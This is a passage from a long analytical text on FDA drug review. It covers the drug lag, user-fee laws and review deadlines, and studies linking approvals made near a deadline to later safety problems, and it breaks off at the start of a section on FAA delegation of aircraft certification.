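Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, could name dozens. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared launches in the two countries from 1962 to 1971, and *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) set out the results in detail.

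By the end of 1971, 82 of the drugs were on sale in both countries. Britain had 43 of them first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 reached both in the same year. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this gap the "drug lag".

A count of this kind treats a major advance and a minor variant as equal, so Wardell went through the medical evidence on individual drugs. The heart drug propranolol was already on sale in America and was an established treatment for angina abroad, but the FDA did not approve it for that use until 1973. Wardell also examined the harm from Britain's more relaxed approach. A few drugs had proved toxic and left the market, but they caused very little of the harm from medicines, most of which came from old and familiar products.

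Britain approved benzodiazepines, a safer type of sleeping pill, for insomnia five years before the United States did. In one of the larger claims about the drug lag, Wardell and Lasagna estimate that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in those five years, and that earlier approval could have prevented a third of the deaths from sleeping pills. The estimate assumes that American doctors would have switched as quickly as those in New Zealand, where health officials recommended the change. The case illustrates how a delay can kill people without anyone noticing, but the number is speculative.

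The FDA took Wardell more seriously than Peltzman. In 1973 it told Nelson's subcommittee that Americans could get treatment as good as anywhere in the world. A year later Richard Crout, who ran its drugs bureau, withdrew that statement and called any lag in important drugs an "inevitable result" of the standards in the law. Wardell testified at the same hearing that the agency had improved markedly. But *The drug lag* (1989) found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain still introduced 114 drugs first and the United States 41. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade it covered. The number of drugs available exclusively in each country had become much more even, with 70 sold only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

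### Years of trials and months of review

None of these studies measures the effect of a shortage of reviewers. A drug may arrive late because the company had to run longer trials, because it chose to launch elsewhere first, or because its application waited in a queue. Only the last cause depends directly on the number of reviewers.

Trials and other research took far longer than review. GAO's *Federal Drug Development Programs* put the time from first research to approval at 7 to 13 years. A 29-month review would be between a fifth and a third of that. Trials also account for most of the increase in total time. According to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, development took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976. Reviews lengthened by about 20 months over roughly the same period.

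The two stages also affect the number of new drugs differently. A longer review mainly delays an already developed drug, while expensive trials can stop a company from starting development at all, particularly if the disease is rare. If the FDA had hired enough people to halve its review times, patients would have received each drug about a year earlier, but most of the cost that Peltzman attributed to the 1962 law would have remained. The separation isn't perfect, because FDA staff also had to examine plans for human trials, and a long review uses up patent life, which makes research less profitable.

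### AIDS and the politics of delay

Until the 1980s, FDA officials had more to fear from approving a drug than from delaying it. In 1974 Commissioner Alexander Schmidt told Congress that hearings attacking the agency for approving a drug were too frequent to count, and that he could not find any about a failure to approve one. Seidman argues that this was because a harmful drug has identifiable victims, who can testify and appear in photographs, while people who die for lack of a drug usually do not know it could have saved them.

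Unlike earlier patients harmed by slow reviews, many AIDS patients followed the research closely enough to know which drugs were in trials. The disease was almost always fatal, and some patients could not expect to live through a 29-month review. Activists in New York founded the group ACT UP in 1987, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

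The FDA responded by opening several routes to drugs it had not yet approved. Under rules issued in 1987, doctors could give an experimental drug, while trials continued, to patients who had a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. From 1988 the agency let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use. In 1990 the government proposed a "parallel track" for people with AIDS who could not take part in a trial. These routes let some patients avoid the queue without the FDA adding any reviewers. They could also make it harder to recruit for trials, since patients who can get a drug elsewhere have less reason to join a study that might give them a placebo.

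The agency also moved AIDS drugs to the front of the queue. It approved the first, AZT, in March 1987, less than four months after the manufacturer applied. Berndt and colleagues note that the agency also gave priority to a disproportionate share of later AIDS drugs. With a fixed number of reviewers, however, putting some applications first makes the others wait longer, so faster review for everyone required more staff.

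Drug companies had resisted earlier proposals to charge them for reviews, partly because Congress might have cut its own funding for the FDA by the same amount. But delay was costing them much more than a fee would. Kronquist puts the loss at an average of $10 million per month of delay, and the application fee under the 1992 law started at $100,000. Even if that estimate is 50 times too high, a company would recover the fee by getting its drug to market two weeks sooner. The industry agreed to pay once Congress had promised to maintain its own funding and the FDA had accepted review deadlines.

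## User fees and review deadlines at the FDA since 1992

Congress wrote a bargain between the FDA and drug companies into law with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Companies pay fees, which the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency commits to act on most applications by an agreed date. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, which it has done six times, most recently in 2022.

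To "act" on an application means to decide it, and the decision can be a refusal. The 1962 default rule still applies, so a drug stays off the market if the deadline passes without a decision.

### Fees and goals

The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. Companies also paid annual fees, which were at first $36,080 for each factory and $6,000 for each product. Berndt and colleagues report that total collections grew from $28.5 million in fiscal 1993 to $149.1 million in fiscal 2002, when fees covered 47% of the cost of reviewing drugs. In fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency collected $1.46 billion, and fees covered about 77% of that cost.

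The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, points out in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the law forbids the government to replace its own funding with fees. Taxpayers' contribution grew from about $186 million in 2002 to about $400 million in 2025. But spending from fees grew more than eightfold over the same period, so the FDA came to depend on companies for most of the programme's funding.

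Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate the goals and record them in a "commitment letter", which goes to Congress with the renewal. BIO (2026), the main biotechnology trade group, describes the letter as a set of timelines and measurable benchmarks. The FDA promises to act on time on 90% of applications in each category, which leaves room for a few difficult cases to run late. The FDA faces no automatic penalty for missing a goal, but it must report its results to Congress every year, and companies can bring up a poor record at the next negotiation.

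### The review clock

Once a company submits a drug application, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If it is not, the agency refuses to file it and does not go on to evaluate the drug. The FDA leaves these refusals out of its performance figures.

The agency gives each application it accepts either a priority or a standard review, depending partly on how novel the drug is and whether patients lack a good treatment. The first agreement allowed six months for a priority review and 12 for a standard one, and a later agreement cut the standard goal to 10. The review period for a drug with a new active ingredient now starts after the 60-day filing period, so the company waits eight or 12 months in all, whereas the period for a new version of an existing drug starts on submission.

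If the company submits substantial new material during the review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months. The agency then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which lists the problems that prevent approval. The company can then withdraw the application or fix the problems and resubmit. A resubmission gets a new deadline of two months for minor corrections or six months for major ones.

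The review clock stops while the company prepares its resubmission, so a drug can take years to reach patients even if the FDA meets every deadline. The cell therapy Ryoncil is an extreme case. The FDA reviewed it three times, in 8.0, 6.0 and 5.4 months, and met its goal each time. Between reviews, the manufacturer, Mesoblast, spent 28.0 and 11.2 months on its replies, which made up two-thirds of the 58.6 months to approval.

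### How much the law speeded up approval

Approval became much faster after 1992. In Berndt and colleagues' data, the average time from application to approval fell from 28.2 months for 1987–92 to 18.6 under the first fee law and 16.1 under the second, which ran from 1997 to 2002. The medians for the same three periods were 23.8, 15.2 and 12.3 months.

The Chamber of Commerce credits the fee law with all of the improvement since 1992. It adds that 70% of new medicines used to win approval abroad first, and that about 70% now win it first in the United States. But approval times were already falling before the law. Berndt and colleagues tried to separate its effect from that older trend, using 662 drugs that the FDA eventually approved. In simplified form, their equation is

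ln T = a + b·t + c₁·n₁ + c₂·n₂ + other factors

T is the number of months from application to approval, and t is the year of application, counted from 1980. For drugs submitted under the first law, n₁ is the number of years since fees began, and for all other drugs it is zero. n₂ is defined the same way for the second law. The other factors include the type of disease and whether the drug had priority. Priority cut approval time by 39%.

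The estimate for b was −0.017, so approval times were falling by about 1.7% a year regardless of the fees. The estimates for the two fee terms, c₁ and c₂, were −0.076 and −0.036. For an average drug, the equation gives an approval time of 24.2 months in 1991 and 14.2 months in 2002. Without the fee terms, the 2002 figure would be 20.4 months. By this estimate, the older trend accounts for 3.8 of the ten months saved and the fee laws for 6.2, or 62%.

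Berndt and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came under the first law, when the FDA could make the easiest improvements. The averages support this conclusion, but the equation is a poor guide to the timing. It multiplies the first rate by five years for a drug submitted in 1997, which reduces the logarithm of approval time by 0.38, but multiplies the second rate by six years for one submitted in 1998, which reduces it by only 0.22. The predicted approval time therefore rises from about 15 months to 17.6 in a single year, whether or not anything changed at the FDA. The 62% also depends on the assumption that approval times would have kept falling by 1.7% a year without the law.

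Approval times remained longer than the review goals because many drugs needed more than one round of review. Under the first law, only 14% of the standard drugs that eventually won approval received it within 12 months, and only 22% of the priority drugs received it within six. The fees also had no appreciable effect on the much longer time companies spent on trials.

The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so Berndt and colleagues could not tell which of them made reviews faster. In 2003, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues had found that approvals became faster as the FDA's staff grew, regardless of who paid for it. If they are right, Congress could have achieved much the same speed by paying for staff with taxes. The advantage of fees was political, since companies were willing to pay for reviewers when Congress was not.

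### Why reviews stopped getting faster

The FDA's overdue backlog has almost disappeared. Companies filed 157 original applications in fiscal 2025, and about 120 were pending at the end of the year. By Little's law, that implies an average review of about nine months, which is close to what the goals allow, so most of the pending applications were reviews in progress. Only one of that year's applications had passed its deadline.

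Since then the deadlines have largely determined how long a review takes. In most years from 2016 to 2025, the FDA approved the median priority drug in about eight months and the median standard drug in about 12, which is the time the deadlines allow for a drug with a new active ingredient. The FDA has little reason to finish early, and reviewers can use the remaining time to examine the evidence.

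Much of the extra money has paid for work other than reviewing new applications. Reviewing an application for a new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four staff-years. At the FDA's averages, reviewing all of a year's original applications would take about 400 staff-years, and the programme has more than 5,000 full-time posts. In fiscal 2025 companies also submitted about 3,700 proposed changes to approved products. Other staff advise companies on their trials, monitor drugs already on sale and run the agency. Some of this work makes the review easier, so the 400 staff-years understate what a fast decision requires.

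### Dependence on industry money

Critics of the fees worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. An agency that gets most of its review budget from drug companies may be reluctant to disappoint them.

The FDA has little financial reason to approve any particular drug. A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the user-fee agreements do not presuppose any particular outcome. Companies also pay annual fees on approved drugs, but a formula in the law fixes how much the FDA should collect each year, so an extra approval mainly spreads the same total over more products. The FDA also turns down many applications at first. Preliminary figures show that it approved 76% of the priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 and 68% of the standard ones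 in the first round of review.

The renewals are a more serious problem. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had $414 million in unspent fees, enough to cover less than four months at that year's rate of spending. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would soon have to find other money or lose much of its review staff. Each new agreement starts with negotiations between the FDA and the companies, and both sides know the agency faces this risk.

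When the Prescription Drug User Fee Act is due for reauthorization, the FDA negotiates with industry behind closed doors and holds separate meetings with patients, consumer groups and academics. In *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) reviewed the minutes of 22 of these separate meetings and concluded that they served mainly as listening sessions. Of the 54 people they could check from the most recent completed round, 45 had ties to drug companies. Insurers and others who pay for medicines were almost entirely absent.

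These ties do not show that the participants argued for what companies wanted. A patient group may take a company's money and also want faster approvals for its own reasons. Members of Congress can reject or amend the agreement, but large changes are risky because they receive it as a finished package and the reviewers' salaries depend on a law that is about to expire.

The fees' effect on the FDA's attitudes is harder to show. David Graham, a drug safety officer there, told a meeting described in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* that the agency's mission was "to approve drugs and make industry happy". He had worked there for almost 20 years by the mid-2000s, so his experience began before the fees did. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a legal article, credits the fee laws with a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and industry, and with faster reviews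 that take fewer rounds. Meeting with the FDA probably helps a company submit a better application the first time, but it also gives the company more chances to influence what the agency will accept.

Public funding would end the FDA's dependence on industry fees, and Carpenter and colleagues' result suggests that this would not slow reviews if the number of staff stayed the same. It is doubtful that the FDA could keep that many staff, because it lost staff in the 1980s, before user fees began, while its duties grew. In practice, ending the fees may leave the agency with fewer reviewers.

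### Staff cuts and fast reviews in 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs but spare drug reviewers. Reviewers rely on other staff to arrange meetings, maintain computer systems and settle policy, so the cuts could still have slowed their work.

According to the FDA, staffing in the Office of New Drugs, which leads most drug reviews, fell slightly, from the equivalent of 1,334 full-time staff working on the fee programme in fiscal 2024 to 1,313 in fiscal 2025. Recruitment fell more sharply. The FDA filled 24 of the new posts it had promised the industry in fiscal 2025, compared with 100 the year before. By September 2025, it had filled 275 of the 352 posts promised for 2023 to 2027.

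The agency also kept meeting most of its deadlines. It met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, many of which were due for a decision after the cuts. For fiscal 2025 it was meeting eight of ten, and it was missing each of the other two because of a single late decision in a category with only a handful of applications. The results for that year were very incomplete, since the FDA had decided only four of the 30 standard applications for new drugs. It did worse on its goals for meetings, notices and written replies, missing seven of 32 for fiscal 2024. The agency may be prioritizing its decision dates over less visible work.

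Two late decisions show how hard it is to attribute delays to the cuts. The FDA took 12.3 months to review Symvess, an engineered blood vessel, against a goal of eight, but it approved the product in December 2024, before the cuts. It also missed an already extended deadline for Forzinity, a treatment for a rare inherited disease. The agency refused Forzinity after 15.5 months, in May 2025, and approved it about a month after the company resubmitted. The review began well before the cuts and ended after them, so the dates alone don't show what caused the delay.

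In June 2025, while some companies worried about slower reviews, the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that its commissioner considered a national priority, with a target of one to two months for a decision instead of ten to 12. It approved the first drug under the scheme that December. If reviewing a new drug still takes 7,849 staff hours, the FDA needs about six people working full-time to finish in eight months, and about 23 to finish in two. The agency can do this for a few applications by taking reviewers off other work. Doing it for every application would require either a large reserve of staff or much less scrutiny per drug.

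### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA opened the renewal process in July 2025. BIO and two other trade groups represented the industry in the talks, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In April 2026 the FDA presented the proposed agreement to consumer groups, who raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. A month later the FDA confirmed that its talks with industry were over, and it published the proposal for public comment in August.

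Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the new agreement, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Many applications fail because of problems at the factory, so companies could discuss their manufacturing sites with the FDA before applying, and again after an inspection. The FDA could then extend the deadline once, by three months, so the company could try to fix the problem and avoid a refusal. This would delay the first decision but could avoid a second round of review. An outside contractor would study why the FDA misses deadlines and why it refuses drugs that it later approves.

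The FDA also wants Congress to halve the fee for applications that include an early-stage trial begun in the United States after 1 October 2027. This would use the fee to influence where companies do research, which has little to do with paying for reviews. In the trade-press column *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) described the deal as the first in thirty years to get "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring".

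After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress, Hobbs wrote that the industry still had to help get the user fee renewal passed. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official did not expect the election result to affect the renewal. The FDA must send the final package to Congress by 15 January 2027.

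## Whether the FDA's deadlines made drugs less safe

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Critics asked whether the user-fee law had pushed the agency into approving drugs too quickly. Faster review might make all drugs somewhat riskier, because reviewers spend less time on each. Deadlines might also do harm by making reviewers who are running late rush the last weeks of work. The second problem would be easier to fix, since it affects only the applications that come close to the deadline.

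### Approvals just before the deadline

The central study is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter published with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, they collected approval times for the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. From 1993 on, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after. Approvals did not cluster this way before the fee law.

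They then counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "black box" warnings (the most severe kind on an American drug label) and cases where the manufacturer stopped selling a dosage form, which can be the first step in quietly dropping a drug. All three were more common among drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline.

The FDA rejected the finding. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA staff could not reproduce the study's numbers. That July, Carpenter conceded some errors in a letter to the journal but argued that the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports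 that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had a safety withdrawal or a black box warning, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The odds of a problem were therefore 13 to 75 near the deadline and 11 to 215 at other times, which gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The usual 95% confidence interval for its logarithm is

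ln 3.4 ± 1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/75 + 1/11 + 1/215)

so the odds ratio itself could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 7.9. The two small counts of problem drugs supply 90% of the sum under the square root. Adding hundreds of trouble-free drugs to the data would hardly narrow the interval, because its width depends mostly on how many drugs went wrong.

Small counts also make the result fragile. If four of the 13 problem drugs near the deadline turned out to have no problem, the interval would include 1, the value for no difference. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch", so enough records were in dispute to change the conclusion. The link remained after the correction, though the relative gap between the groups shrank.

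### The 2012 follow-up

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the data to 1,034 new drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. It first estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, that chance appears to have been 17.5 times as high in the sixth month after the 1992 fee law as in the sixth month before it. The ratio was 2.1 for the fourth month and 1.5 for the eighth. The paper describes these ratios as relative to a common baseline, but its figures for the same month before and after the law are reciprocals of each other (0.057 and 17.5 for the sixth), which suggests that they compare the same month across the two periods.

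There is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, because approvals moved when the deadline did. For standard drugs under the 12-month deadline, the ratio was 11.7 in month 12 and 0.4 in month 10. After the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, the ratio rose to 7.8 in month 10 and fell to 3.8 in month 12.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease each drug treated, how many earlier drugs treated it, priority status, the company's previous approvals and the year of application. The results below compare drugs approved within two months before the deadline with all others, using confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

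| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The interval for withdrawals is extremely wide because withdrawals are rare. The data are compatible with either a modest or an enormous increase in risk, so the central estimate of 6.9 deserves little weight. The result for discontinued dosage forms, which had supported the case in 2008, was no longer statistically significant.

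The FDA's economists disputed this study as well. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) says that the study contains several clear data errors and leaves out other obvious factors that could explain the link. With corrected data and more controls, it found no statistically significant relationship. A later study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), concluded that the information reviewers have before approval generally does not predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. RAPS reports that the study covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, and that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome.

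A null result from a sample this small is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless. If 28% of those drugs won approval near the deadline, as in Carpenter's corrected data, a rough calculation suggests that the odds of a black box warning would have to be about 2.4 times as high near the deadline for the difference to be statistically significant, and the odds of withdrawal about four times as high. The study could easily have missed a doubling of the risk. Its authors also worked for the agency whose decisions were in question, and Carpenter was defending his own published result, so an independent test would help.

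### Are the hard cases simply decided last?

Suppose reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and spend longer on doubtful ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier on average even if nobody had rushed.

In 2008, Carpenter and his co-authors found that drugs approved just before the deadline did not look unusually risky. They were no more likely to be the first of their kind, to have gone before an outside advisory committee, or to treat a disease that put many people in hospital. In 2012 the researchers also matched these drugs with similar ones approved at other times and still found more problems with those approved near the deadline. But these checks use general characteristics of a drug. They don't record whether a reviewer saw something worrying in the trial results, which is usually why a reviewer delays a decision.

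The drugs approved after the deadline provide a better argument. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, they should be the riskiest, because their reviews took longest. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) instead found that drugs approved just before the deadline had a substantially different record from both those approved later and those approved very early.

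This doesn't settle the matter, because a late approval usually involves more than a slow review. The researchers counted months from the original application. If the FDA refused a drug at its first deadline and approved it a year later, on the deadline for the resubmission, they put it in the comparison group of drugs approved at other times. That group probably contains many such drugs, because most standard drugs approved under the first fee law took longer than 12 months. This may also be why Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, while only 28% of those in Carpenter's data were approved then.

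The approval times also suggest that some of the "other" drugs probably had a deadline rush of their own. After the fee law, the ratio for priority drugs fell in the eighth month and then jumped to 9.7 in the ninth, which is when a six-month deadline expires if the FDA has extended it by three months. The ratio for standard drugs with a ten-month deadline also jumped in month 13. If some of the "other" drugs were rushed, the true effect of rushing is larger than the estimate.

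The second round of review pushes the estimate the other way. A company whose drug the FDA has refused may run another trial, lower the dose or accept a stronger warning, and reviewers get several more months to examine the evidence, so late approvals could be safer. The low risk among early approvals, the high risk near the deadline and the lower risk afterwards would then appear even if reviewers never hurried, because easy drugs are approved early and the most doubtful ones are reviewed twice.

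The best answer to this objection is a comparison with the years before 1992, when reviews had no deadline. The 2012 study reports, in a supplementary analysis, that drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than drugs approved at the same point in the review in those earlier years. If hard cases were naturally decided at that stage, they should have been in the earlier period too. But doctors and regulators have become better at detecting side effects, so later drugs would have more recorded problems even if the deadlines had no effect.

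Some direct evidence also suggests that the FDA rushed its reviews. In a 2003 survey by the government's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to discuss applications and described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label sets out the dose, the warnings and who should not take the drug, so rushing it could cause harm even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. The 2012 study also found that advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs before approval once deadlines applied. Drugs approved near the deadline seemed even less likely to get such a review, but this was statistically significant in only one of two models.

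A hurried reviewer could still lean towards approval, even though a refusal would also meet the deadline. Carpenter argues that missing a deadline hurts the agency mainly by damaging its reputation, because investors and patient groups start asking questions. A refusal can bring the same complaints, whereas the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear.

### Approvals at the end of the month and year

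Reviewers may rush even without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. American approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving, when other countries had no increase. Approvals rose before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe.

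No law requires these agencies to finish reviews in December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a rush to improve the annual figures should happen then. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The difference was clearer in the European data than in the American data, where it fell just short of statistical significance. The December drugs had even more reported adverse effects in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December.

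The researchers also tested whether the drugs approved in December were harder to review. These drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked than drugs approved in other months, and had not spent longer under review. Companies also did not appear to be aiming for a lenient month. Cohen and colleagues used the dates of applications since 1998 to work out which drugs should have reached their deadline in December, and found that these had no more adverse effects than others.

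That last result rules out one alternative explanation, but it also casts some doubt on the main one. Since the FDA tends to decide at the deadline, drugs with December deadlines should be more likely than others to be approved that month. If rushing in December made drugs more dangerous, this group should have somewhat worse safety records. Its records were slightly better, although the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a small harmful effect. The drugs approved in December may differ from others in some way the researchers could not observe.

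The study's estimate of the harm is even less reliable. It multiplies 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 adverse effects per drug and by the 20% increase to get about 18,500 extra reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which would mean roughly 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, and many adverse effects go unreported.

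### Faster review as a whole

This evidence on deadlines doesn't show whether faster review in general made drugs more dangerous. Several researchers have compared drugs approved before and after the fee law, and their answers depend partly on what they counted. Berndt and colleagues found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn from the market stayed about the same. A 2014 study in *Health Affairs* counted black box warnings as well as withdrawals and found that the two together had become more common. According to PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals*, the study estimated a one-in-three chance that a drug approved since 1992 would receive a black box warning or be withdrawn within 25 years. In 2014, no drug approved after 1992 had been on sale for 25 years, so that figure must be partly a projection.

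Both measures have problems. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that withdrawals are rare and can depend on factors other than a drug's safety. Warnings are more frequent, but the FDA may have become more willing to issue them, particularly after Vioxx. A before-and-after comparison also picks up other changes, such as changes in the kinds of drugs companies developed.

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, avoided some of these problems by comparing individual drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions, even after controlling for how widely doctors used the drug, the patients' age and condition, the drug's novelty and whether it was already on sale abroad. Once Olson controlled for review speed, whether a drug had come under the fee law made little difference. This suggests that any harm from the law came from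 faster reviews and not from the FDA's dependence on company money. But the fastest reviews go to priority drugs, and statistical controls may not fully separate the risk of a quick review from the risks of using a powerful new drug on very ill people.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues later studied speed and deadlines in the same group of drugs, which makes their work more useful for telling the two effects apart. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that they followed 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. About a third had at least one later safety event, for a total of 123 events: three withdrawals, 61 black box warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. Drugs approved near the deadline had significantly more of these events, so a separate team using a broader measure of harm found the same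 link as Carpenter.

Drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days had fewer safety problems. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* quotes the researchers' suggestion that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, so reviewers can finish sooner. Some quick approvals also came near a deadline, such as those of priority drugs approved in their sixth month. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short review is dangerous in itself. It also shows that an application's difficulty affects how long its review takes, and the same confounding weakens the case against deadlines.

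Two research teams found a link between deadlines and later problems, but FDA economists working from their own data did not. Some harm from rushing is plausible, and the staff survey makes it more so, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence against faster review in general is weaker, because Olson's and Downing's results conflict.

### Life-years gained and lost

Faster review may have let through some dangerous drugs, but it also gave patients useful ones sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that quicker access under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most about 56,000.

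The researchers calculated the gain by estimating the economic value of having drugs on sale earlier, at $14–31 billion, and converting it to life-years at $100,000 each. They did not count patients whose lives a drug had prolonged. About $7–11 billion of the value was extra profit for drug companies. The remaining $7–20 billion went to patients and is equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which still exceeds the loss, but only narrowly at the low end. The method also relies on what people pay for a drug as a guide to how much good it does, which was the weak point in Peltzman's study of the 1962 law.

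The estimate of the loss is an upper bound in one respect. It attributes to the first two fee laws every death caused by drugs that companies submitted under them and later withdrew, which assumes that a slower review would have kept all of those drugs off the market. Some would surely have won approval anyway, because rare side effects often appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug. But the estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, which were far more numerous than withdrawals in Downing's data.

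The 2012 deadline study contains a more alarming figure, with each safety withdrawal associated with 29,741 additional reports of adverse events involving a death. If the drug had caused every reported death, and each death had shortened a life by only one year, the years lost from two withdrawals would exceed the whole 56,000. Carpenter and colleagues call their figures suggestive only, for the same reasons that apply to the December estimate. The gap between their figures and that estimate shows how little anyone knows about the number of deaths involved.

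The comparison by Philipson and colleagues supports speeding up drug review, at least on their assumptions. It doesn't show that strict deadlines were the best way to do it, because the gains came from the fee laws as a whole, which also funded reviewers. Carpenter argued in 2008 that Congress should rely more on funding staff and less on deadlines.

A smaller change would be to relax the deadline for drugs that are not quite ready. Spending an extra month on the 28% of drugs that the FDA approved just before the deadline would lengthen the average review by only about eight days. But a fixed extra month would probably fail because reviewers would treat the later date as the new deadline, as they adjusted when it moved from 12 months to ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved at busy times, so that reviewers could look at them again after the rush and before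 they went on sale.

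## How aircraft certification was delegated to manufacturers, 1958–2012

While the FDA used company fees to hire more reviewers, the FAA let aircraft manufacturers' own engineers do much of the agency's reviewing. The practice predates the FAA, and it grew until a manufacturer could choose and manage the people who checked its designs on the government's behalf.

### What certifying a design involves

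An airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. An aircraft cannot enter service until the FAA has finished its work.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel of five experts that reviewed the FAA's aircraft certification process, describes how a design wins approval. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle the "certification basis", the list of regulations the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. If a feature is so new that no rule covers it, the FAA writes a special condition for that design alone. The manufacturer then submits certification plans, which set out the analyses, tests and inspections it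 will use to show that the design complies.

Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings. Engineers review thousands of calculations and test results and make compliance findings, each a decision that some part of the design meets a particular requirement. FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The process usually takes five to eight years. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies and the FAA has to find that it does, but the law allows the FAA to authorise someone else to make the finding.

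A new version of an old design is easier to certify, because the manufacturer can apply to amend its existing certificate, as Boeing did 13 times for the 737 between 1967 and 2018. Under the "changed product rule", changed parts, and any parts the change affects, must normally meet current regulations, while the rest keep their earlier approval. A changed part can sometimes meet an older regulation instead, for example if the newer one would add little safety or be impractical. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost the whole design again.

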